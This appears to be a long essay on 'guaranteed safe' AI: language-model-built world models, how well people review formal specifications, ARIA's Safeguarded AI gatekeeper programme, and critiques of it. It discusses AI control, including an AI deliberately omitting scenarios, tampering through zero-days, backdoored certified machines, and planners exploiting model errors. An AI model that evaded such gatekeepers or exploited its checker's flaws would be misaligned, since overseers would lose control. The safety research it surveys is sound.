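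Finding the exact rules matters more in some tasks than in others. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), which offers one of the few direct checks, reports that in a block-finding task, agents with an exactly correct program solved 95% of episodes, while agents with an inexact one scored zero. In Minesweeper, none of the 149 programs checked was exact, yet agents scored 0.676 on the easy version, not far below the 0.762 they would have scored with the true rules.

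When nobody can run the experiment that would settle a question, a verifier can again require a plan to pass under every surviving program. But the language model may never have proposed the true one. Murphy's system looks for new candidates when its predictions fail. That is useful in a laboratory, but if the system wrongly predicts that water is safe, the correction may come too late to prevent harm.

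### From games to power grids and epidemics

Several groups have moved on to models of real systems, and some have used real measurements. The results are encouraging for systems scientists already understand fairly well.

Models of power grids can be missing variables because solar farms and batteries feed the grid through inverters, whose behaviour depends on software that manufacturers often keep secret. In *A Novel Method for Differential-Algebraic Dynamic Model Discovery in Power Systems*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had several language-model agents propose equations in parallel, while a coordinating agent compared the best ones and suggested variables that might be missing. The resulting model of a generator had an average error of 0.19% under conditions outside its training data. In *LLM-DMD*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had earlier used a single language model for the same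 kind of task.

Both tested their methods on simulated equipment, using a standard model grid for the generators. Wang and colleagues also gave their system the main state variables, so it had to find only the remaining ones. A real inverter might have a protection mode that never switched on during recording. The equations would then fit every measurement but leave out what the inverter does in an emergency.

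Data can also be very scarce. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, took a published model of how the kidneys regulate potassium and replaced one hormone mechanism with a constant. A language model then had to replace the constant with a mechanism, using real measurements taken at five times under each of four diet combinations. In every run, the system settled on mechanisms close to the one removed. That is impressive for 20 time points, although the language model may have already known the published mechanism. That mechanism was itself a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to data, so matching it doesn't prove that kidneys work that way.

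Wahl and colleagues found several explanations that fit recordings from real neurons about equally well. Most of them added an extra slow potassium current to the standard model, but they differed in what else they added. Reporting all of them is more useful to a safety engineer than reporting only one, because it shows which conclusions depend on an arbitrary choice among them.

In *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling*, Datta, Guan and colleagues (2026) added a readable step before the code for simulating an epidemic. A language model turns a written scenario into a diagram of how people move between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. After other AI agents check the diagram, a language model writes the simulator, which the system fits to COVID-19 data. For example, the checks reject diagrams in which people recover without having been infected. They also reject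 simulators that fit the data well but produce a negative number of infected people.

An epidemiologist could spot many of these mistakes much more easily in the diagram than in the code. Wrong diagrams led to wrong projections in more than 87% of cases. The remaining cases are more worrying. In one example, the adjustable numbers compensated for the wrong diagram, so the curves looked right. People who only compared the curves with the data would have accepted the model, then used it to predict the effects of a policy that depends on the faulty part.

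Published tests may also overstate how well these systems perform. Health agencies often revise their figures heavily, and *Are LLMs Ready for Neural-integrated Mechanistic Modeling?* (2026) follows common practice by using the fully revised figures, which aren't available in the first weeks of an epidemic, when decisions are most urgent.

Human behaviour is the hardest part to carry over. When Datta and colleagues let the infection and recovery rates change over time, the average error of their national model fell from 0.212 to 0.043. Using a neural network to set the rates reduced it further, to 0.022. But letting the rates vary more freely makes the model explain less, even as it fits past data better. If the infection rate falls in March, for example, the model doesn't show why. People may have stayed at home because of an order, fear or the weather, and these explanations lead to different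 predictions about what happens if the government closes the schools.

Datta and colleagues also built a version that uses data on people's movements to represent behaviour, and it followed the main trends in weekly deaths in several places. Movement data can reasonably stand in for behaviour when modelling the past. But to judge a new policy, someone has to assume how people will move under it, and a language model has no records of that to learn from, however well it writes code.

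## How can people check a model too large to read in full?

AI systems can now find proofs easily and small programs can check them, so the safety of a plan depends mostly on whether the model and the specification are right. People have to judge that, but a model of a whole region's water supply could run to tens of thousands of lines.

Specifications are already the weak point in ordinary software. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an unaided AI agent resolved 85.0% of a set of real software issues. Asking the agent to write its own specification first did not help, but giving it a correct one raised the rate to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification tool.

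A commenter objected that people judge even a few hundred lines of formal text badly. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, pointed to laws in reply and gave other reasons for hope. If the world divides into natural abstractions, the best formal descriptions could be "shockingly compact". People also already review huge formal texts. Google's codebase has several billion lines, and he says that at least three people have reviewed each line. AI assistants could help, but he warned that reading their explanations can't replace understanding the formal text, because the explanations are often untrue.

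Compact models are more plausible for pumps and bacteria than for consent. The other reasons depend on how well people review formal text, with and without help, which researchers have tested.

### How well people judge formal specifications

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold at stated times. For example, G[0,10](tank > 1) means that the water in a tank stays above one metre from time 0 to time 10. For each specification, participants had to decide whether every route it allowed would win the game, some allowed route would lose, or no route could satisfy it.

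Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every allowed route won. A participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

The participants tended to approve the specifications. They did fairly well on valid ones, but when a specification allowed the robot to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they had found one way to win. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

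Difficulty with the symbols does not seem to explain the results, because Siu and colleagues also presented specifications as indented English and as decision trees, and neither format made a significant difference. Participants still preferred the English. The researchers also found 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

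A follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), gave 55 people a simpler choice between "valid" and "invalid". Some participants had to draw three winning routes before approving a specification, or one losing route before rejecting it. This doubled the time they took, but they scored 66% or 67%, not significantly better than the 62% scored by people who drew nothing. When they wrongly approved a specification, the winning routes they had drawn often did satisfy it, but they had missed losing routes that it also allowed.

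One participant used a better method by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A verifier does something similar when it lets an adversary pick the worst probabilities in a range.

These were short sessions with many beginners, and each person worked alone. Engineers who had maintained a water model for years would presumably do better. But Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar pattern among programmers. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions and AI-written conditions that the results were supposed to meet. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct conditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

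These results make Google's three reviewers per line less reassuring. If each reviewer independently had a 49% chance of noticing an error, all three would miss it about 13% of the time. But some errors are much harder to see. One function in the study returns the values that two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect condition for it sometimes demanded repeats, and only 10% of participants rejected that condition. Three independent reviewers, each with a 10% chance of noticing the error, would all miss it about 73% of the time. Google can also learn from software that fails and then fix it, which people checking a specification meant to prevent catastrophe could not do.

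Attempting a proof can reveal some errors that readers miss. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports 14 specification errors in a set of test problems. Human review alone found nine of them, proof attempts alone found two, and both methods found the other three. In the nine cases that only people caught, a machine had already proved the wrong statement.

People can also misread a formal language by treating it as ordinary mathematics. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 300 − 500 = 0. If an engineer used natural numbers to require that "stock minus demand" never falls below zero, Lean would accept a proof of that requirement even for an empty tank. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of Lean specifications, found that hazards of the language affected 48 of 80 problems. In 21 problems, the specification misrepresented the original description.

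### Do explanations and AI assistants help?

Kaufman and Murali also tested explanations, mostly written by language models. On average, plain-English comments did not make the programmers more accurate. Comments that left out part of the condition seemed to lower accuracy, which was 54.3% with these comments and 62.7% with no comment, but the study established a significant difference only between incomplete comments and exact ones. People who read the incomplete comments were still more confident than people who read none.

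This supports Dalrymple's warning about assistants. An incomplete explanation of the water model might describe what happens when a plant fails but leave out the assumption that a crew always arrives. A reviewer could agree with every sentence in it and never look for that assumption.

Evidence on writing specifications is thinner. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025) compared the work of 16 students before and after they could use ChatGPT. ChatGPT did not improve their specifications, and the students who trusted it least tended to do best. The study took place in 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence of how well current models draft specifications. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports an 85.7% task success rate in a study of seven students using an AI tool. Those students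 had tests that would pass only if the specification was correct, which people lack when they write down a new goal.

Length is another problem. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking software, a person reviewed specifications instead of reading the code that AI wrote from them. The AI suggested correct properties that the person had not stated, but once the specifications passed a few pages, it sometimes dropped whole sections without saying so.

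### Giving people less to read

A reviewer doesn't need to read everything in a formal project. Suppose a theorem states that every household has water. The reviewer has to know how the project defines "household" and "has water", and what those definitions depend on. She can skip anything that appears only inside the proof, because Lean checks that part.

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that makes this separation automatically. One theorem about random motion depended on 227 items, and the tool cut the list for human review to 14. It removed an average of 94% to 99% of the items in three projects that consisted mostly of proofs, but only 27% in a cryptography project that consisted mostly of definitions.

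A world model is more like the cryptography project. It consists largely of definitions and assumptions about pumps, rivers and people, and nearly all of them can change what a safety theorem means. People would still have a lot to read, so they would have to divide up the reading, and the model would have to be in a form they can follow.

The Topos Institute, a research group that applies category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together, develops software called CatColab for this purpose. Its aim, according to the institute's *CatColab*, is to let anyone contribute in a language they find comfortable, whether ordinary sentences, a flowchart or equations. A new model can start as plain text. People can then draw a diagram, such as a stock-flow diagram, in which stocks are quantities that build up, like water in a tank, and flows are the rates at which they change. The diagram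 is also a mathematical object, and *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) explains that this kind of approach keeps a model's structure separate from its layout. People can therefore move a box to make the picture clearer without changing the model.

Since June 2026, CatColab users have been able to join stock-flow diagrams at the stocks they share (Topos Institute, *CatColab v0.6*, 2026). One team could draw how the river fills the town's tank and another how the tank supplies the houses, and the software would connect the two diagrams at the tank. Each team would then review a part it understands.

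But the software can't check whether both teams mean the same thing by "tank". The first team might count all the water in it, while the second counts only the water above the outlet pipe. Each diagram would be right on its own, but the combined model would count water that nobody can pump out. Somebody still has to review the connections. It's also unclear how much diagrams improve checking. The decision trees in the capture-the-flag study didn't help, though a picture of pipes and tanks may suit its subject better than a tree of logical conditions.

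### Recording who checked what

When many people each review part of a model, the project needs a record of what they approved. In Dalrymple's 2022 design, a version-control system tracks every change to the model, the status of each stakeholder's review, where people defer to others, and where they agree to disagree. The record of deference seems especially useful. If 40 people approved the section on filters but 39 of them deferred to the same engineer, only one person checked it.

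Some tools for this kind of checking already exist for mathematics. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalise economics papers in Lean, has a dashboard that shows each statement from a paper beside its formal version. When a reviewer confirms that the two match, the project stores the reviewer's name, the time, any comments and a hash (a short code that changes whenever the text changes) of the formal statement. This checking is the project's main bottleneck and its most common source of errors. For example, a formal theorem may assume something it was supposed to prove.

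Approvals can also go out of date without a simple record showing it. Suppose a toxicologist approves the sentence "the plant never enters Failed". A month later, an engineer redefines "Failed" to exclude failures shorter than a day. The sentence and its hash haven't changed, but the sentence no longer rules out those shorter failures.

Programmers handle a similar problem with lockfiles, which list the exact version of every component a program uses, directly or indirectly. Dougherty (2024), in *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, asks why lockfiles and the standard tool Git would not be enough for world models. These tools would detect the new definition of "Failed", but Ammann wants tools that also work with a model's meaning. For example, one engineer might raise the town's demand while another lowers the tank's capacity in a different file. Ammann would want the system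 to identify the constraint that the two changes violate together, instead of only showing which lines differ.

### Testing a specification with examples

A record shows that someone approved a specification, but not that it matches what people meant. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls translating informal wishes into checkable specifications a grand challenge for the age of AI-written code, and argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct. But a system can test the specification by asking users about concrete examples, which they may judge better than formulas.

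Lahiri looks for two kinds of fault. A specification is too strict if it rejects an outcome that people accept, and too weak if it accepts an outcome that they reject. (He calls a specification without the first fault "sound" and one without the second "complete".) To find weak specifications, a program can take correct outcomes, change them into wrong ones, and count how many of the wrong ones the specification rejects. The same idea works for the water plant:

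| What happens during the year | Residents' judgement | "The plant never enters Failed" |
|---|---|---|
| The plant works throughout | Acceptable | Accepts |
| The plant fails briefly and the storage tank supplies everyone | Acceptable | Rejects |
| The plant fails for a week and the taps run dry | Unacceptable | Rejects |
| The plant works throughout, but there is lead in the water | Unacceptable | Accepts |

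The second row shows that the specification is too strict, and the last row that it is too weak.

Such tests can catch errors that experts miss. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the answer to appear in both lists, and experts had labelled it "strong". An automated test showed that an empty answer always satisfies the specification, which doesn't require the answer to include the shared elements. Across the evaluation, the tests revealed three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that people had missed.

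People will answer only so many questions, so a system should ask about the examples that matter most. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, has a language model write several programs for the same request. It looks for inputs for which the programs give different results and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who correctly evaluated AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

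Comparing drafts on a specific case could help residents and engineers agree on what "interruptions must be short" means. If one draft allows six hours without water and another allows two days, the system could describe a 20-hour interruption and ask whether it is acceptable. The answer would determine which draft to drop. People might disagree about the answer, but it is better for them to argue about it before deployment than after.

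Dalrymple proposes a more ambitious version of this, in which AI systems search for trajectories that would surprise or appal people. Hurley and colleagues found that people choose poor examples themselves, so they similarly suggest showing reviewers edge cases automatically. People would then not have to imagine how a rule could go wrong, which was what they did worst in the experiments.

But a system that generates trajectories from the model can produce only what the model can represent. The plant's model has no variable for lead, so the last row of the table would look exactly like the first. To find this gap, somebody has to describe events in ordinary language or collect them from accident reports, and then check how the model would represent them. People also have no obvious way to notice a scenario that the AI system omitted, whether accidentally or deliberately. Using several separately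 built systems would reduce this risk, but less if they all learned from the same sources.

### Translating a specification back into English

Another check is to translate the formal specification back into plain language and compare the result with the original request. If the AI model that writes the translation has also read the request, its translation may reflect the request instead of the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore has one model translate the specification without seeing the request, and a second model compare the translation with the request.

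In one example, the request was to remove the front element of a list. The specification looked almost right but removed the last element instead. The first model described it as returning "all elements except the last one", and the second model detected that this didn't match the request.

Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. They scored each method by averaging the share of good specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. The two-step method scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, compared with between 79.6% and 84.0% for a single model that saw both texts.

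Most of the two-step method's improvement came from rejecting fewer good specifications. When the single model also received a list of harmless rewordings and common mismatches, it caught 95.9% of the faulty statements in Lean, compared with 88.4% for the two-step method. The two-step method may therefore be the wrong choice for a safety review, where a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time but a missed fault can end up in a certificate. Its advantage also nearly disappeared with the strongest judge, so it may matter less as models improve.

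The method assumes that the original request is right. If residents ask only for "an uninterrupted supply", a faithful specification will not mention contamination, and the comparison will show no mismatch. People also shouldn't rely on the translation alone, because in the earlier experiments English versions did not help people judge a specification. It seems better to use translation to find mismatches and then show people a concrete example of each.

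### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, combines many of these ideas. Dalrymple designed the programme and led it for almost three years.

In its original 2024 thesis, ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI system's actions and keep them within agreed limits. One part of the programme would develop the mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would demonstrate the result in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that a good demonstration would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

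In November 2025 the programme cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple had already expected to reject every applicant for the main grant. General-purpose AI models were improving faster than he had predicted, so he thought they would soon have most of the required abilities without special training. The programme moved the money to the mathematical tools and widened their scope from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware, auditing groups of AI agents and handling more informal knowledge.

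The programme later dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned mainly to cybersecurity, though existing first-round projects continued. Nora Ammann, who had helped shape the programme from the start, took over as director in spring 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann also gives up the programme's original route to influence. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and wants to make society more resilient instead, partly because companies had made powerful models openly available sooner than the programme had assumed.

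Proofs about software have already worked well in practice. In an earlier American programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Ammann's programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple had proposed a verified firewall as a first demonstration, partly because power grids and water systems now use internet connections instead of dedicated wires.

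Work on models of the physical world continues on a smaller scale. The company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled their work mathematically. It also leads the programme's research on how people and AI systems work together. Other teams work on the theory and on software for shared models. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) notes that ARIA largely funds the Topos Institute's British branch, which demonstrated CatColab to the programme's researchers.

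The change makes sense as a way to get useful results before the programme ends in late 2027, but the programme's most visible results will provide less evidence about the original idea. A proof about a firewall needs a model of a computer, which engineers designed to follow exact rules. A verified firewall would not show that people can write and check a good model of a drought, or of how residents respond to one.

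Ammann still includes scientific models, such as those of epidemics, climate and the economy, among the possible applications. She suggests that the aim for these may have to shift from correctness to consistency. Nobody can prove a model of an economy correct without a complete and certain description of that economy, which nobody has. But a machine can check whether the parts of a model contradict one another. In a regional water model, it could find that the demand forecast assumes 400,000 residents while the hospital plan assumes 350,000, or that more water leaves a pipe than enters it. Removing such errors is worthwhile, but a consistent model can still be wrong. The check would find no error if both parts assumed 350,000 residents when the region had 400,000.

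### Whose model is it?

Even careful reviewers may disagree about what the model should contain, and some of these disagreements are about facts. Suppose the water company's engineers believe that a Degraded plant fails before repairs finish at most 10% of the time, while an independent engineer believes it could be 20%. The model can cover both estimates with a range that goes up to 20%. With the figures from the earlier example, this raises the highest chance of failure within three weeks from 0.59% to 1.18%. Tests on the filters could eventually narrow the range.

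People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and no test on a filter can settle that. A patient who depends on home dialysis may want a far lower limit than a neighbour who could easily buy bottled water. It helps to record the two kinds of disagreement separately, but a region still has to combine them somehow, and the method can decide the result. Suppose three council members consider a plan:

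| | Estimated chance of failure | Highest acceptable chance | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.2% | 0.1% | Reject |
| Ben | 0.6% | 0.5% | Reject |
| Carla | 0.2% | 0.5% | Accept |

If the members vote directly on the plan, they reject it by two to one, but if they first settle on the middle estimate, 0.2%, and the middle limit, 0.5%, the plan passes. Neither method is obviously wrong. Settling the numbers separately makes it easier to see what the decision depends on, but here it produces a result that most members oppose.

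Dalrymple's bargaining method avoids simple majority rule but lets a few people with extreme views block everything. Ammann's programme has sought researchers in economics, law and the social sciences to study such questions, including how groups can deliberate about acceptable risk and how to bargain when people's preferences are only partly known. She also wants accountable institutions, so that people can contest a specification after it is in use.

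A formal vocabulary can exclude people. Topos Institute's *The Sun is Good* (2025) considers how the city of Berkeley could let everyone with a stake contribute to its zoning policy. If the city asks for numerical ratings, it leaves out people who can't express their views that way. If it accepts plain text, officials can combine the contributions however they like, and nobody can trace how they reached their conclusion. The essay suggests choosing some participants by lot, as for a jury, and using software such as CatColab to translate between different kinds of model. AI systems would propose ways to clarify each person's model, and the person would choose among them. The AI systems would not write a single consensus model for everyone to accept.

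Making models explicit can also show that the real disagreement is different from the one people are arguing about. In the essay's example, a couple argue about sunscreen and cite medical evidence, but she mainly wants him to listen to her, while he dislikes pressure and has an almost religious feeling that the sun is good. More data on skin cancer would not resolve this. Similarly, residents might argue about a new treatment plant's failure rates when their real complaint is that the company ignored them last time.

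The essay also warns that relying too heavily on legible public models harms what the models leave out. The water model, for example, contains plants and households but no river. During a drought, the scheduler could keep every tap running by pumping the river nearly dry, and the certificate would still be valid. If anglers complained, officials could point to a public model that experts had reviewed line by line, while the anglers would have only their own account of what they saw.

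The same thing could happen with a model that nobody can read, and a legible one at least lets the anglers discover that the river is missing. But they have to know about the review, and somebody has to be willing to add what they ask for. The essay goes further, arguing that there is no "ground truth" to compare models with, only other models. That seems too strong for a water supply, where bacteria make people ill whatever model they believe in. The claim is more persuasive about what a model should include, since no measurement can determine whether the region ought to care about the fish.

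Adding the river would give the reviewers more to read, and they would have to decide how low the water may fall before some households go without.

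## Why might a plan proved safe in the model still fail in the world?

Suppose the reviewers add the river to the region's model, agree on how low it may fall, and approve the model. A verifier then certifies a year's maintenance plan for all forty plants. Even if the proof is correct, the region could still lose its clean water.

The model may leave out something that matters. If all the pumps get their electricity from one substation, and the model doesn't include electricity, a blackout there would stop the water even though every plant still counts as Working in the model.

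The model's numbers may be wrong. If the model assumes that a Degraded plant fails before repairs finish at most 10% of the time, but the true rate is 30%, the risk over three weeks can be three times the certified limit.

The planner may favor plans that depend on the model's errors. A model of forty plants will underestimate wear at some of them, and a planner that is short of crews will tend to leave those plants unserviced because they look safest.

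Finally, the world may change, partly because of the plan. Operators who used to walk round their plant every morning may stop once a scheduler watches the readings. But the failure rates in the model come from years in which those walks caught leaks early. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar problem with self-driving cars. A car may drive a million miles safely, but that record no longer predicts the risk if people get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They advise designers to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

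The causes of these failures need different remedies. More measurements can correct an inaccurate failure rate, for example, but they won't reveal a substation that nobody thought to include in the model.

### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. For AI systems that act in the physical world, he expects proofs to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods.

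Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

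The dangers that worry AI researchers most are much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data on its starting state, and when Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

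Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety proof needs a true model, but not an exact one. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. Similarly, she would show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a patient. She would compare each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the wider defence system she wants to build on it is too hard for current technology. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is more pessimistic. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he compares the biological knowledge that such proposals need to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

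Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggested a simpler approach in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the DNA sequences it considers safe, and engineers would prove that a synthesis machine can't make any others. This is much more feasible because it is a rule about outputs, like the cap on maintenance hours. But people's safety would depend on the board's list, which the proof doesn't cover.

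Dickson also says advocates believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martinez Suñe objected that the position paper's specifications can allow some probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a rate of zero. He is right about the paper, but a proof that the probability of harm is at most, say, 1% applies only within the model, and the probability in the world could be higher.

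Dickson also argues that the buyer of a certified machine cannot easily tell whether it is the machine described in the proof. It might contain a backdoor or a manufacturing defect. Ammann would combine certificates with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. At a water plant, this could show that the certified version of the scheduler is running, but somebody would still have to visit the plant to check whether the pumps match their description.

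### "Any strategy must rely on assumptions"

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to people who doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. They argue that every way of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

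This argument works well as a comparison with testing. A company that tests its scheduler on last year's data also assumes that next year will be similar, and may never write that assumption down. Explicit theories have improved safety in other fields too. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade now. They credit a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering. The theory was very useful even though it never described a bridge completely. Engineers could also learn from the bridges that collapsed.

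The reply is weaker in two respects. First, a model makes explicit only the assumptions that somebody wrote into it. The region's model doesn't state that the electricity never fails, so a reviewer can't cross that assumption out. Second, some precautions work without an accurate model. A large storage tank protects a town from many kinds of failure, including some nobody has predicted. The town can also decide not to give an AI system control of its pumps.

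Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system has to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, which suggests that accurate models of the world are possible. Even if they are, the accurate model could be inside the AI system, in a form that nobody can read. People would then check its plans against a less accurate model than the one it used to make them.

How much the reply achieves therefore depends on the domain. Ammann thinks the approach suits problems that science already understands well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as managing electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complained in response that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. A water system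 is a good candidate by Ammann's standard. It is much less clear that a collection of such systems would contain an AI with wider abilities, though securing water and power would leave it with fewer easy targets.

Working examples would help settle the argument. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Gabin Kolly, who wrote *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, had hoped for early demonstrations in something as simple as a Super Mario game. Segerie later reviewed the plan's progress and called the lack of prototypes his main concern.

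### Does the model have to contain every software flaw?

A reader of Kolly and Segerie's post asked what a formal world model would have to include in a very modest case, where the goal is a screen that shows which Python program is running on a computer. An AI system might tamper with the screen through a "zero-day", a software flaw that the defenders don't yet know about. The reader asked whether the model would have to list every such flaw, or whether engineers would have to verify the whole computer first.

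Someone suggested that the model could instead reject any action for which it can't rule out a zero-day, so it would not need to recognise one. The first reader found this somewhat more hopeful, since it is easier to show that one action is harmless than that a computer has no flaws. But the reader still doubted that anyone could do this soon for useful actions.

In a discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, a sceptic argued that if the model can't tell an attack from ordinary code, it has to reject all code, however cautious it is. If it can tell them apart, it probably needs to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system it checks. A defender of the paper answered that the model has to predict only what matters for safety, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The sceptic was not persuaded, arguing that almost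 anything might affect what matters for safety.

Both have a point, and which is right depends partly on how engineers let the AI system act on the world. If the scheduler can send each plant only the word "service" or "wait", the model needs to cover the small program that reads those words and very little else about computers. If the scheduler can install new software on the pump controllers, the model has to cover whatever that software might do. Restricting the system's actions therefore reduces what the model has to cover, but it usually makes the system less useful.

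### How a planner finds the model's errors

A model can be right on average and still mislead a planner. Suppose every available plan really has a 90% chance of keeping the region's water clean. The model estimates this chance correctly for most plans, but rates one in twenty at 99% and another one in twenty at 81%. The errors cancel out, so if the manager picks a plan at random, the model's estimate is 90% on average.

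A planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find an overrated one. If each plan independently has a 5% chance of being overrated, the chance that at least one of n plans is overrated is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is overrated | Average predicted success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 90% |
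| 10 | 40% | 93.6% | 90% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 90% |

The planner may also miss a better option. Suppose one of the 100 plans has a 95% chance of success, and the model rates it correctly. The planner will pass it over whenever any of the other 99 is overrated at 99%, which again happens about 99.4% of the time.

This is model exploitation, and a hard search is enough to cause it, even if the planner can't tell that the model is wrong and isn't trying to deceive anyone. Certificates don't prevent it. If some plans rely on a range that leaves out the true failure rate, their certified risks may be lower than those of plans whose ranges include it, and the planner will choose them.

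Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting inside a model, have seen this happen. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent in a learned model of a video game in which the player tries to survive monsters' fireballs for as long as possible. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting properly. It survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, where a player that moved at random lasted 210. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, so that the agent could not rely on the model's flaws. Average survival fell to 918 time steps in the model but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

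Thanard Kurutach and colleagues reported in the same year that agents tended to exploit regions where the model had too little data. The team trained a group of models to track uncertainty, which made it harder for an agent to exploit the mistakes of any one model.

Another remedy is to deduct points for uncertainty. In a method called MOPO, which Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues published in 2020, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and receives an adjusted reward:

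adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r is the reward that the model predicts for taking action a in state s, u is an estimate of how wrong the model may be there, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is an upper limit on the error, the adjusted score can be a lower bound on how well the policy will do in the world. In the example with 100 plans, suppose u is nine points for the plans the model misjudges and zero for the rest. With the penalty, an overrated plan drops from 99% to 90%, and the planner chooses the plan that really has a 95% chance.

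But the method needs a model that indicates where it is unreliable. In the discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, the defender pointed out that neural networks often make confident mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and that training five of them instead of one doesn't seem to help much in practice. For example, a network trained to distinguish types of tank may instead learn to distinguish night from day. Other networks trained on the same photographs could easily do the same, so their agreement would be little evidence that they can tell the tanks apart. The defender hoped that Bayesian methods, which keep track of many hypotheses, would do better, but the sceptic doubted it.

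The penalty also makes the planner avoid unfamiliar options. A new type of filter might be much safer than the old one, but the planner would be less likely to choose it until somebody had collected enough data on it.

Programs that people can read have the same weakness. Aguilar Martín's board-game program passed its tests even though it lacked the tie-breaking rule, and it misled the planner that relied on it.

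A planner can succeed even when its model is flawed. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was how the soft rubber of the bat meets the ball, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot beat most people, although nobody had proved how large the approximation's error could be.

### Checking the optimised advice of ACAS X

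Aviation engineers have compared an optimised plan with a second model on a very large scale. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent collisions between aircraft, advises pilots how fast to climb or descend. Its designers made a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move, and a computer searched for the advice with the best expected score. The score falls a lot for a near collision and a little for disturbing the pilot. The search produced a huge table of scores for different situations.

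In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues built a separate model that describes the aircraft's motion with differential equations. For each piece of advice, they worked out a "safe region", the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows that advice will avoid a near collision. A near collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. They proved the regions correct with a theorem prover. A program then compared them with the table's advice at 648,591,384,375 points.

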